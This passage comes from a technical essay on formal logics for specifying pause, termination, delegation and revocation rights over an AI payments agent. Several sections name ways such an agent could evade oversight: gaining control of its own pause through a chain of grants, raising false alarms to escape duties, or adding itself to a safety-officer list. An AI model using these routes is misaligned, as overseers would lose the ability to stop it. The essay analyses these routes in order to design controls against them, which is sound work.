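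Markovich stresses that making the statement is not enough. She could sign a transfer of Trump Tower to her reader before witnesses, and it would have no effect. But her truth condition uses a box, so it also holds in any state where the speaker stays silent. It would therefore give the user a power to terminate in every state where he issues no order. She acknowledges that her formula allows "trivial" powers and leaves the problem open. Dong and Roy avoid this case by using a diamond instead. They add that deleting states cannot represent a cancellation, because the deleted states are no longer available.

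*Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024) starts from programs instead. Its models record the facts, each party's ability to change them, the claims and duties between the parties, and each party's powers. One type of action changes facts and another changes legal relations, and the logic has a complete set of rules for both. In the payments example, *pay* changes a fact, while the officer's order changes a duty. An earlier draft, *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic* (van Eijck and Ju, 2016), takes the same approach and describes its model as a gross oversimplification because it leaves out time.

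Dong and Roy note that van Eijck and Ju's logic can describe sequences of actions and choices between them in more detail than their own. However, van Eijck and Ju exclude cases in which a third party changes what two others owe each other. Under that restriction, the safety officer could not change what the agent owes the company, so the specifier would have to define the duty to halt as one the agent owes the officer.

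Rong and Ding, whose logic does include time, express a power as

◇[officer]XO_agent halted,

meaning that the officer can now see to it that the agent ought to halt at the next stage. They concede that ◇ stands for physical possibility, which Hohfeld distinguished from legal power. If the officer's console goes offline, the formula becomes false, although nobody has taken away her authority. Rong and Ding suggest a conditional alternative, under which an order at any stage from now on is followed by the duty. This remains true during the outage, but it would also be true if she could never give an order. The company needs both formulas, the second for her authority and the first to check that she can use it.

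### What an order leaves physically possible

None of these powers stops a process. In Dong and Roy's logic, this is provable. One of their axioms lets a specifier translate a statement about a fact after an act into a statement about the situation before it:

[officer, t₁]p ↔ (precondition of t₁ → postcondition of t₁ for p).

The precondition of t₁ is ¬halted, and t₁ doesn't change any facts, so its postcondition for *halted* is *halted*. Hence [officer, t₁]halted is equivalent to ¬halted → halted, which is false whenever the agent is running. A running agent is still running immediately after the order, but it now has a duty to halt. Dong and Roy prove their system complete by using similar axioms to translate every formula about orders into one about ordinary duties. They doubt that the translation yields much insight into powers, because the resulting formulas are complex.

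Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, extend the point to whole processes. They describe what people and programs can do with a *Petri net*, a diagram in which an action can happen only if certain places hold enough tokens, and each action removes tokens and adds others. A separate list contains the powers and duties in force, and rules update it whenever an action happens. Marino and colleagues prove that changing these rules never alters which actions are possible. The rules only react to actions, so they cannot block any sequence of actions that could happen without them.

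The list and the net can therefore be inconsistent. In their example, a broker sells goods for an owner. If the broker becomes insolvent, the power to sell lapses, but the broker still has the goods and can sell them. The table adds the corresponding problems in the payments example.

| Problem | Broker | Payments example | Repair that adds no new powers or abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| an action is possible without a power | the insolvent broker can still sell | the agent's bank password still works after the termination order | change the system so that the action is impossible |
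| a power is impossible to use | the power to sell outlasts the goods | the company has removed the officer's console | withdraw the power |
| a duty is impossible to fulfil | a creditor has seized goods that the broker must sell | the chief executive cancels the termination after the agent has shut down | withdraw the duty |

Marino and colleagues accept only repairs that remove something, because adding a power or an ability could legitimise a design error. They say that additions need a separate justification. This restriction is sensible for the agent's password but would be perverse for the safety officer. If her console is missing, the company should install a new one, and its original reasons for giving her the power are justification enough. The paper's model also updates the list after an action even if the party performing it lacks the power. If an intruder pressed the officer's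 button, the agent's duties would change as if she had pressed it, unless the specifier gave the intruder's act a separate name.

Other logics describe the removal of abilities. In *I Would If I Could* (2026), an update can grant or revoke the actions available to an agent. Revoking *pay* would make payment impossible through that action, which is closer to what most people mean by an off switch. But the company still needs the order, just as it needs norms alongside hard constraints, because the agent may find another way to pay. Marino and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning that agents may combine permitted tools to exceed the limits their designers intended.

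## Pauses, resumption and deadlines

Pause and termination orders both forbid the agent to continue working, but someone can lift a pause. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which computer scientists use to describe how systems behave over time, can express the difference. Its formulas are true or false at each stage of a *run*, a complete sequence of states. "Eventually" is written Ev here instead of the usual F, because F already means "forbidden".

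- Gφ is true if φ is true now and at every later stage.
- Ev φ is true if φ is true now or at some later stage.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is Rong and Ding's U with the two formulas in the opposite order: ψ is true now or later, and φ is true until then.
- φ W ψ, the *weak until*, is true if φ U ψ or Gφ is.

Let *ordered* mean that the operator has just ordered a pause, *lifted* that she has just lifted it, and *ended* that the safety officer has just ordered termination. These formulas should hold at every stage:

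ordered → (F(agent:pay) W lifted)

ended → G F(agent:pay)

With U in place of W, the pause formula would imply that the operator will eventually lift the pause, which the company cannot guarantee. With W, a pause that she never lifts forbids the same payments as a termination would. After she lifts it, payments depend on the rest of the policy, and a veto may still forbid some of them. If the agent tries to lift the pause itself, *lifted* stays false and the prohibition continues.

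*Reasoning about Normative Update*, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, studies prohibitions of this kind, which come into force under one condition and last until another holds. In their system, a prohibition also ends as soon as the agent breaks it, unless the condition that triggered it is true again. If that condition were *ordered*, which is true only for a moment, the agent could make one payment during the pause, accept the sanction, and then pay the other invoices without further violation. The condition should be *paused*, which stays true as long as the order is in force.

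### Norms in plain temporal logic

It would be simpler to leave out the deontic operator and write ¬pay W lifted. But that formula is false in any run where the agent pays during the pause, so as part of a specification it is a hard constraint. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, gives a further reason to doubt that LTL is suitable for norms. He imagines a privacy act with three sections:

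1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the organisation for having collected it. But the organisation never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed.

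He translates a prohibition on A as G¬A. If permission is the absence of a prohibition, permission to do A is ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to Ev A. The act then becomes:

- ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)
- order → Ev personal
- G¬personal → G¬medical
- Ev personal → Ev medical

Governatori introduces the symbol ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some stage and ψ holds then or later. He needs it because the obvious formula for "collection is forbidden and happens anyway", G¬personal ∧ personal, is never true.

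All four formulas are true of the organisation's run, so by this test it complied with the act. The third is true only because the organisation collected personal information, which makes G¬personal false. This illegal collection has removed the ban on collecting medical information.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. Permission to do something does not mean that anyone will do it. On Governatori's translation, "the operator may pause the agent" would be false in every run where she never needs to. Their alternative is to use LTL to classify runs. A run violates the act if

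Ev(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬Ev destroyed))).

This is true of the organisation's run because the organisation collects medical information without an order. A similar formula is true of runs that comply fully, and another is true of runs that comply only because the organisation destroys the information it should not have collected. Every run falls into exactly one of these three classes.

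Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one translation. But he thought it useless to describe the lawful runs directly, because people would first have to work out which runs are lawful. He has a point. The formula for violations doesn't mention permission, because Alechina and colleagues replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with "has a court order". If a new law permitted hospitals to collect it without an order, someone would have to find and rewrite every formula that relied on the replacement. Their formulas are still enough to check whether a given run broke the rules.

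A company could therefore write its norms in a deontic language and have software derive the temporal formulas. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines temporal operators with separate operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, and shows how to translate part of this logic into LTL without making the formulas unmanageably long.

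### Duties with deadlines

Governatori distinguishes *maintenance* obligations, whose content must hold the whole time they are in force, from *achievement* obligations, whose content must hold at least once in that time. A pause gives the agent a maintenance obligation not to pay. The agent breaks it with its first payment, and has fully complied only if it has made no payment by the time the operator lifts the pause. A duty to send a report within a minute is an achievement obligation. The agent complies as soon as it sends the report, and breaks the duty if the minute ends before it has sent one.

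An agent can never break an achievement obligation that has no deadline, because it could always still comply. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a tool that checks each of an agent's actions against a contract. The tool needs an extra check at the end of the session for such obligations.

Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, defined an operator for the duty to achieve one thing before another happens. The same four logicians give a version that names the agent in a companion paper, *Meeting the Deadline*. O_a(ρ ≤ δ) means that a must achieve ρ before δ becomes true. Let *reported* mean that the report has gone out and *due* that its deadline has arrived, and let E mean "in some possible future". Their simple definition is then:

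O_agent(reported ≤ due) = ¬E(¬[agent]reported U (due ∧ ¬V_agent))

The duty holds if, in every possible future where the deadline arrives and the agent has not yet seen to the report, the violation marker is true by then. If the deadline never arrives, the duty is empty, because the agent cannot violate it. The duty also continues after the deadline. That is right for a traffic fine, which the driver still owes after the due date, but wrong for a conference paper, which is no use to the organisers once submissions have closed.

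The definition oddly gives the agent a duty to do whatever it will inevitably do. For example, if the agent is certain to send a report in time, the formula is true even if nobody has asked for one. Dignum and colleagues think this happens because the definition makes a missed deadline sufficient for a violation but not necessary. Their stricter definition makes it both. It also requires the deadline to arrive in every possible future, and it keeps V_agent permanently true after a missed deadline and permanently false after a timely report.

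With only one marker per agent, this is too strong, because an agent that has sent one report on time could never violate any other duty. Dignum and colleagues suggest tying each violation to a particular obligation, though they warn that separate markers can hide a conflict between two duties. The logic in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) has a related limitation. A duty there requires that nobody violate the norm again before the deadline, so an agent cannot have two obligations with different deadlines at once. An agent with several reports to send needs a logic without that restriction.

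These definitions treat time as a series of separate stages. Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* that continuous time raises problems that such definitions cannot solve. The payments example does not need continuous time because whole seconds are precise enough.

### A report due during a pause

At second 0, the user asks the agent for a report within 60 seconds. At second 40, the operator pauses all of the agent's work. She lifts the pause at second 100, and the agent sends the report at second 110. Whether the report is late depends on how the pause affects the agent's duty to deliver it within 60 seconds.

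| Rule | Deadline | The report at second 110 | If she never lifts the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clock runs on | second 60 | late | the agent is in violation from second 60 |
| the clock stops | second 120 | on time | the agent neither fulfils nor violates the duty |
| the duty lapses | none | voluntary | the agent has no duty |

If the clock keeps running during the pause, the agent cannot avoid a violation unless it has already sent the report by second 40. If it sends the report during the pause, it disobeys the operator, and if it waits, it misses the deadline. The agent would then have a violation on its record because of the operator's decision, and an agent designed to avoid violations would have a reason to avoid being paused. But some deadlines protect other people and should not move. If the report is a warning to the safety officer about suspected fraud, the clock should keep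 running and the company should exempt the report from the pause.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes enforceable contracts for AI agents, has a stricter rule for deadlines. A contract must close by its deadline, and the software terminates it early if further idling might make it miss the deadline. If the payments agent worked this way, a long pause would end in termination.

Stopping the clock is probably the best default for ordinary work. *Due* then becomes true after 60 seconds in which the agent was free to work. An agent that wasted the first 40 seconds has only 20 left after the pause, so it remains accountable for its own delay. But if the pause never ends, the deadline never arrives, and the duty is empty under the simple definition. The stricter definition requires the deadline to arrive in every possible future, so the mere possibility of an endless pause means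 that the agent had no duty to report even at second 0. The company could make the operator accountable for the delay she causes by giving her a deadline of her own, such as a duty to lift any pause within a day or refer it to the safety officer.

Letting the duty lapse is the simplest rule and suits reports that the pause has made pointless. However, it excuses an agent that was about to miss its deadline. If the agent can provoke a pause by raising a false alarm, it can escape any duty, whereas stopping the clock would only give it more time. Under all three rules, a violation from before second 40 should stay on the record.

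### Suspended duties in Symboleo

Symboleo, a language for legal contracts developed mainly at the University of Ottawa, has suspension built in. Sharifi, Parvizimosaed and colleagues introduced the language in *Symboleo*, and *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*, by Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues, gives a fuller account. A forerunner, Daskalopulu's *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes*, represents a pizza order as a set of states, each with different obligations. Daskalopulu asks what should happen once a seller who failed to deliver has paid damages. The buyer's original duty to pay could return, the contract could end, or new duties could replace the old ones. A pause raises much the same question about the agent's duties.

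A duty in Symboleo has a debtor, who must fulfil it, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. It may also have a trigger, which creates it, and an antecedent, which must be true before it takes effect. While the contract is in effect, the duty can change state as follows.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| not created | created | the trigger occurs but the antecedent is not yet true |
| not created | in effect | the trigger occurs and the antecedent is true |
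| created | in effect | the antecedent becomes true |
| created | discharged | the antecedent expires, or a party cancels the duty |
| in effect | fulfilled | the debtor does what the duty requires |
| in effect | violated | the debtor fails to, for example by missing a deadline |
| in effect | suspended | a party uses a power to suspend the duty, or the whole contract goes into suspension |
| suspended | in effect | a matching resumption occurs |
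| in effect or suspended | unsuccessfully terminated | a party uses a power to end the duty, or the contract terminates unsuccessfully |

Powers also start as created or in effect, and a party can suspend and resume them. A power terminates successfully when its holder uses it and unsuccessfully if it expires unused. A contract takes effect on an agreed date after its formation. While active, it may be in effect, suspended, or waiting for a new party to replace one who has withdrawn. It ends in successful termination, unsuccessful termination or rescission. Rescission returns the parties to the position they were in before the contract. Some duties, such as confidentiality, *survive* the contract and also stay in force while it is suspended. The agent's duty to keep its logs should be one of them.

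The main example is a sale of meat by an Argentinian producer to a Canadian supermarket chain. If the buyer misses the payment date, the seller gains a power to suspend delivery. If the buyer then pays with a late fee, the buyer gains a power to resume it. The state machine records whether a duty was suspended by a power or because the whole contract was suspended, and only a resumption of the same kind restores it. Resuming the contract therefore doesn't restore a duty that was suspended separately by a power.

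A suspended duty cannot move directly to violated or fulfilled. An agent therefore cannot break the duty by waiting, but a report sent during the suspension would not count towards fulfilling it.

Pausing an agent in Symboleo takes more than suspending its duties. If the operator suspends the agent's duty to pay invoices, the agent no longer has to pay them but is not forbidden to. The operator also needs a power to create a duty not to pay, which Symboleo allows. In an energy contract that Parvizimosaed and colleagues specify, the grid operator has a similar power to penalise a supplier by creating a new duty to pay.

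The operator's power to suspend should cover only the agent's duties. Suspending the whole contract would also suspend its powers, and a party can only use a power that is in effect, so the safety officer could not terminate the run during the pause.

Symboleo handles deadlines inconsistently during a suspension. The meat contract sets delivery for a fixed number of days after the contract takes effect, so its clock keeps running during a suspension. A duty that resumed after that date would presumably be violated immediately. But in the version that Parvizimosaed and colleagues give to their checking software, the delivery timer pauses during a suspension. For the report due at second 60, the agent would be in violation at second 100 under the contract's rule, but would have 20 more seconds under the software's rule. A company that checked one version and enforced the other could be wrong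 about which reports were late.

The software also found that the meat contract might never end. If the seller suspends delivery and the buyer then misses the deadline for paying late, nobody can resume delivery, so the contract stays active forever. The payments agent could get stuck the same way if the operator left the company during a pause that only she could lift.

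## Delegation, revocation and conflicting orders

The operator in the payments example goes off shift at six, and the agent keeps paying invoices overnight. Before she leaves, she gives a deputy her right to pause and resume the agent. The policy must specify whether she still holds the right, whether she can take it back, and whether the deputy can pass it on.

In *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2014) present a *logic of propositional control and delegation*. Exactly one party controls each proposition and can make it true or false. Here the operator controls *paused* and the agent controls *paying*. The new notation is:

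- ◇_i φ is true if i can set the propositions it controls so that φ is true, provided everyone else leaves theirs alone.
- controls(i, p) stands for ◇_i p ∧ ◇_i ¬p.
- i ⇝_p j is the action of i giving control of p to j. It is possible only if i controls p.

Transfers can go inside the box and diamond of dynamic logic. Before the handover,

⟨operator ⇝_paused deputy⟩controls(deputy, paused)

is true. A transfer doesn't change the truth of any proposition, so a pause in force at six stays in force, and the deputy can lift it. An operator who hands over before leaving therefore avoids a deadlock in which only an absent person can resume the work.

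Transfers can also depend on conditions. In one example from van der Hoek and colleagues, agents raise flags to request a resource, and whoever holds it passes it to the next agent in the ring with a raised flag. Deputies on a rota could pass on the right to pause in the same way.

Control in this logic is an ability, so the policy has to state the norms separately. Control over *paused* is a power in Hohfeld's sense only because the policy also contains paused → F(agent:pay). This definition of control fits pausing better than terminating, because a safety officer who controlled *ended* could make it false again and revive a run that was meant to end permanently.

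### What exclusive control leaves out

After the handover, the operator can no longer pause the agent, even if she sees a fraudulent payment on her phone on the way home. To share the right, the company can replace *paused* with two propositions, *pausedA* for the operator and *pausedB* for the deputy, and add

paused ↔ (pausedA ∨ pausedB).

Either of them can now impose a pause, but neither can lift the other's. This is cautious, but it brings back the deadlock if the one who imposed a pause goes home without handing over.

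The operator also cannot take the right back. Only the deputy can return it, which would restore everything to how it was before the handover. The deputy could instead give it to someone else, since anyone who controls a proposition can transfer it.

Van der Hoek and colleagues sketch a version that separates using a right from passing it on. One list records who can set each proposition, and another records who can transfer control of it. If the operator is on the second list for *paused*, she can move control from its present holder to anyone, including herself. If she gives control to the deputy, he can pause and resume the agent but cannot delegate that right, and she can revoke it at any time. However, the second list never changes, so if she left the company, nobody could appoint another deputy. They suggest adding further levels, each governing transfers at the level below. The operations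 director could then choose who appoints deputies.

None of this determines who is responsible for the deputy's mistakes. An earlier logic by Norman and Reed, which van der Hoek and colleagues discuss, treats delegation as a matter of responsibility. One of its axioms is that if i sees to it that j sees to it that A, then i sees to it that A. Under this axiom, an operator who gets her deputy to pause the agent has paused it herself. If she only transfers control and he then acts on his own initiative, the axiom doesn't apply, so a company that wants her to remain accountable needs a separate norm.

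### A chain of grants that ends with the agent

Suppose that the operator may delegate the right to pause to a deputy. A deputy may leave it with the scheduling program until the next deputy logs in. The IT department allows the scheduling program to hand any of its tasks to an available AI agent. Each rule looks harmless, and they may come from three different documents. Let *grant* be a choice between the transfers they allow:

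(operator ⇝_paused deputy) ∪ (deputy ⇝_paused scheduler) ∪ (scheduler ⇝_paused agent)

The company wants this formula to be true:

[grant\*]¬controls(agent, paused)

It is false, because after three valid grants the payments agent controls *paused* and can resume its own work. Control is exclusive, so nobody else can pause it. A computer can find such chains of grants, but the specifier must first list the allowed transfers. In the basic logic, any party may give anything it controls to anyone, so the safety officer could give the agent control over its own termination in one step.

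Proposals for AI agents usually limit delegation by *attenuation*, the rule that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states it as four conditions on a derived grant. Its permissions and its scope must fall within those of the original grant, its budget must not exceed what remains of the original's, and it must end no later than the original. If a holder makes several grants at once, their combined budgets must also fit within what remains. For example, an approver who can clear €100,000 a month could not give two deputies €60,000 each.

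*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is asked only to summarise documents but inherits the right to change them. Attenuation prevents this kind of leak, but it still allows the chain above. The operator had the full right to pause, so every later holder can have it in full as well, and all four conditions are met.

Delegation with a limit on chain length, a type listed in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), works better. With a limit of one, the deputy can use the right but not pass it on. The operator could still delegate directly to the agent, so the company needs a rule that nobody may give an agent, or any program the agent starts, an oversight right over that agent. Removing the last transfer from *grant* makes the formula true.

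Even then, the agent may be able to end its own pauses without holding the right. If the scheduling program holds the right and resumes work whenever an agent asks, the payments agent does not control *paused*, because ◇_agent keeps everyone else's propositions fixed. The formula would therefore be true of this system, even though the agent can end a pause by asking.

### Withdrawing a grant

A different problem arises when several people can grant the same right. Suppose the operator and the safety officer have each given the deputy the right to pause, and he has passed that right to a night desk run by a contractor. The operator then withdraws her grant.

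Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) define what should happen in *VERA*, a scheme for revoking authority among AI agents. They draw grants as arrows in a graph, starting from trusted sources. A party has authority if at least one unbroken chain of grants leads to it. Write reach(G) for the parties that chains in the graph G lead to. Withdrawing a grant e should then remove the authority of exactly these parties:

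reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where \ means "without". They are the parties whose every chain included e. The deputy and the night desk both keep their authority, because the safety officer's grant still supports it.

Two simpler methods can give wrong results. A *tree cascade* revokes the right of the recipient of the withdrawn grant and of everyone further down the chain, so the deputy and the night desk would both lose a right they should keep. A cascade limited to one organisation's records can revoke too few rights. If the safety officer had never made a grant, the night desk should lose its right along with the deputy, but the company's records might not include the contractor's staff.

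These cases are not rare in software that coordinates several agents. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in the agent framework LangGraph. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one grantor, and in 8, agents were shared across organisations. A tree cascade would have removed 320 shared agents that had another valid grantor, and their method preserved all of them.

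If the operator and the safety officer withdraw their grants to the deputy at the same moment, the software has to remove both grants before working out whether he still has authority. Software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and then merges the results would leave him with authority that no one is granting, because either grant alone is enough to sustain it.

Liu and colleagues describe removing too many parties as a failure of availability and removing too few as a failure of security. This is reasonable for an agent's permission to pay. For an oversight right, removing too many can also be a failure of security, since the deputy may be the only person awake who can pause the agent. But if the company suspects the deputy of fraud, it should withdraw every right he holds, whoever granted it. Liu and colleagues' definition also doesn't cover rights that need several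 grantors at once, such as two-person approval, where one grantor's withdrawal should be enough to end the right.

A withdrawal also takes time to arrive. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a cascade can reach every recipient and still miss a message or prepared transaction they have already sent. A payment that a deputy cleared at 5:59 might go out at 6:01, after the deputy has been dismissed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants for high-risk actions, checked online at the time of use. This suits the agent's permission to make large payments, but a short-lived right to pause is riskier because nobody can use it if it expires before the next deputy logs in.

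### "Continue" against "terminate"

Delegation lets more people give the agent orders, which makes conflicting orders more likely. Suppose the user orders the agent to continue with its invoices and the safety officer orders it to terminate. In standard deontic logic, these opposed obligations make the specification contradictory. Practical policy languages have rules for choosing which one prevails. These languages are mostly used to allow or deny individual requests, so "continue" becomes a rule permitting the agent's next payment, and "terminate" becomes a rule forbidding it.

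In Cedar, an authorisation language, a forbidding policy overrides a permitting one. The authoriser allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it, and otherwise denies it. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the order of evaluation makes no difference. The authoriser therefore refuses the agent's next payment, which is the right verdict.

However, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the authoriser ignores any policy that produces an error. If the policy implementing the officer's order looks up a time stamp that is missing from her message, Cedar ignores the prohibition and the user's permission allows the payment. A safer design puts the condition in the permission, so that the agent may pay only if no termination order is in force. If checking that condition produces an error, Cedar ignores the permission and denies the payment by default.

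XACML, an older standard for access control, lets the specifier choose a *combining algorithm*. OASIS, the consortium that maintains it, gives three examples in its 2024 draft of version 4.0. *Deny-overrides* refuses the payment, *permit-overrides* allows it, and *first-applicable* follows whichever applicable rule comes first in the list. The ITU (2013) edition of version 3.0 also lists *deny-unless-permit*, which sounds cautious but allows the payment, since a single permission is enough. Users can also define their own algorithms.

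The specifier can also rank particular rules. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) use statements that give one rule priority over another. In one of their examples, a payments agent may not make high-value payments on its own, but a permission for payments with a treasury officer's approval has priority over that prohibition. Cedar's fixed rule would block the approved payment unless the specifier wrote the exception into the prohibition. To resolve the conflicting orders, the company would give the termination rule priority over the user's rule, and the payment would be refused.

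*Defeasible deontic logic* builds priorities into inference. A *defeasible* rule supports its conclusion unless contrary rules defeat it. In the version that Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) give in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, a theory consists of facts, rules and a relation > between rules, read "is stronger than". Write ⇒_O for a rule that creates an obligation:

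- r₁: continued ⇒_O pay
- r₂: ended ⇒_O ¬pay

An obligation is provable if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite is weaker than some applicable rule supporting the obligation. If the company adds r₂ > r₁, the agent has a provable duty not to pay. Without a ranking, neither duty is provable. Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter a park and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. If both rules apply and neither is stronger, entering is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

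This is a sensible way to avoid contradiction but a dangerous default for a stop order. An agent that treated every action as permitted unless it was provably forbidden could keep paying after the officer had ordered termination. If it needed a provable permission for each payment, it would have to stop. The ranking of rules must also contain no cycles. If two rules each outranked the other, the agent would have both a duty to pay and a duty not to.

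Rules that support the same conclusion can together defeat the rules against it. Suppose two users order the agent to continue, the officer's rule is stronger than the first user's, and the bank's freeze order is stronger than the second's. The duty not to pay is then provable, although neither the officer's rule nor the bank's defeats both users' rules alone.

Some logics derive the ranking from the rules themselves. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), a more specific obligation overrides a more general one. This works well for exceptions written by a single author, but when there are several authors, a more specific rule prevails even if its author has less authority. If the officer's rule is "after a termination order, do not pay", the user could add "after a termination order, pay if the invoice is urgent", and the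 user's rule would prevail.

Prohibitions can also work against safety. Suppose the user adds a rule that nobody may terminate the run before the agent has paid the last invoice. This conflicts with the rule permitting the safety officer to terminate it. The table gives the verdict on both conflicts.

| Method | The agent's next payment | The officer's termination |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, or XACML with deny-overrides | refused | refused |
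| XACML with permit-overrides | allowed | allowed |
| XACML with first-applicable, officer's rules first | refused | allowed |
| named priorities for the officer's rules | refused | allowed |
| defeasible logic without a ranking | neither forbidden nor permitted | neither forbidden nor permitted |
| defeasible logic, officer's rules stronger | forbidden | permitted |

Only the methods that rank the officer's rules above the user's give the right answer in both columns. A company can still use Cedar if it prevents users from writing rules about termination, but then the protection comes from controlling who writes the rules.

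### Who may change the rules

The user's ban on termination raises the question of whether he could make such a rule. Roy and Kulicki (2020) study similar conflicts in *Legal Permissibility and Legal Competences in Hierarchical Systems with Strong Permission*. They call a permission strong if an authority has explicitly issued it, whether or not it covers every way of doing the act. Their example is an EU member state that makes a law contrary to EU law. On one interpretation, the state lacks the ability to make such a law, so the law has no effect. On the other, the law is binding but impermissible, so the state should change it and may face punishment.

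Suppose the board has explicitly permitted the operator to pause the agent at any time, and a department head then forbids pausing on the last day of the quarter. If the department head lacks the ability to restrict the operator, the ban is void and she may pause the agent. If he has the ability but lacks permission to use it, the ban binds her until someone repeals it, and she has to choose between breaking a rule and letting a suspicious payment go out. The first interpretation is safer here because it lets her stop the agent. The second is safer when the safety officer gives a stop order despite instructions not to, because the order then still binds the agent.

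Roy and Kulicki relate the lack-of-ability interpretation to the legal maxim that higher law prevails over lower, and the lack-of-permission interpretation to the maxim that later law prevails over earlier. In their model, as in the one by Dong and Roy, the result of acts that change norms can depend on their order. If the user could cancel a termination order, as the chief executive can, his "continue" would undo an earlier "terminate". A delay in delivering the user's message could then reverse the outcome. The specifier can prevent this by making the absence of a termination order a precondition of the user's act.

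Most companies will still want to let departments add their own rules. Joshi and colleagues describe as an open problem a protocol that would let a lower authority extend a higher one's rules but not override them. They hope such a protocol would stop *authority creep*, in which staff gradually raise the limits on what an agent may do alone until it has powers that nobody decided to give it.

Adding a rule can override an existing one. Under default-deny, the board forbids whatever it doesn't mention, so any permission a department adds reverses a refusal. If departments may add only prohibitions, they cannot give the agent new permissions, but they can still take away the operator's right to pause it. The board therefore has to mark which acts it has decided and which it leaves open. XACML's first-applicable algorithm can do this if the board's rules are listed first, since a department's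 rule then takes effect only where no board rule applies.

Definitions are harder to protect. Joshi and colleagues let a rule apply to a whole class, such as health records. Adding a new type of record to the class extends the rule without changing its text. They count this as an advantage, and it does save work. But a department that maintained the list of safety officers could add the user to it, which would give him the officer's rights even though the board's rules had not changed and still came first. The payments agent could also add itself if it maintained the list.

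## Duties that arise when a stop order is ignored

A termination order gives the agent a duty to halt, but the agent may keep running anyway. Suppose the company has an on-call engineer who can cut the agent off from the bank by hand, and that its policy covers when the agent should page him. One night the safety officer orders termination, and these four sentences are true:

1. The agent ought to halt.
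2. It ought to be that if the agent halts, it does not page the engineer.
3. If the agent does not halt, it ought to page the engineer.
4. The agent does not halt.

The third sentence is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a fallback duty that applies only once someone has broken another obligation. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out that deontic logic has trouble with sets of this form. Claßen and Delgrande give his example in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*: you ought to help your neighbour; if you help, you should tell them; if you don't help, you shouldn't tell them; and you don't help.

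### Chisholm's and Forrester's paradoxes

Let *halted* mean that the agent halts and *paged* that it pages the engineer. In standard deontic logic, the most natural translation leads to a contradiction:

1. O(halted), the first sentence.
2. O(halted → ¬paged), the second.
3. ¬halted → O(paged), the third.
4. ¬halted, the fourth.
5. O(halted) → O(¬paged), from line 2 and the axiom that distributes O over a conditional.
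6. O(¬paged), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(paged), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬paged), from line 7 and the axiom that obligations do not conflict.

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The contradiction depends on line 4, so a company could test this specification on obedient agents for years and find nothing wrong. The specification fails when the agent disobeys, which is the only time the third rule matters.

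Dropping the axiom against conflict does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we could still derive lines 6 and 7, and that the remaining rules let us prove from any such pair that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

The other obvious translations are consistent, but they make one of the sentences redundant. The second sentence could become halted → O(¬paged), to match the third. A conditional with a false first part is true, so this follows from ¬halted. Or the third sentence could become O(¬halted → paged), to match the second. This follows from O(halted), because "if it does not halt, it pages" is true in every world where the agent halts, so a company that wrote its fallback duty in this form would add nothing to its policy. For the same reason, O(halted) entails, under this translation, that if the agent does not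 halt, it ought to delete the logs.

James Forrester published a related paradox in 1984. In his example, Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do so gently. Claßen and Delgrande suggest a milder case for machines, in which a household robot should leave a valuable vase alone but must be gentle with it whenever moving it is unavoidable. For the payments agent, suppose that running is forbidden after a termination order, but that if the agent runs, it must run read-only, which means that it may look at records but not pay anyone or change anything. Then:

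1. O(¬running), the prohibition.
2. running → O(readOnly), the fallback duty.
3. running, the breach.
4. O(readOnly), from lines 2 and 3.
5. O(readOnly → running), because running read-only is one way of running.
6. O(running), from lines 4 and 5.

The agent therefore has a duty to run, which contradicts line 1.

In Forrester's case the agent breaks the main duty and fulfils the fallback duty in the same act, so treating one duty as later than the other does not help. Pasotti (2015) argues that standard deontic logic fails in such cases because it cannot express time, preferences or action. The main solutions each add at least one of these.

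### Conditional obligation over ranked worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that this is too crude, because someone who fulfils a fallback duty reaches a better world than someone who does not, though still an imperfect one. The logic therefore needs several levels of acceptability.

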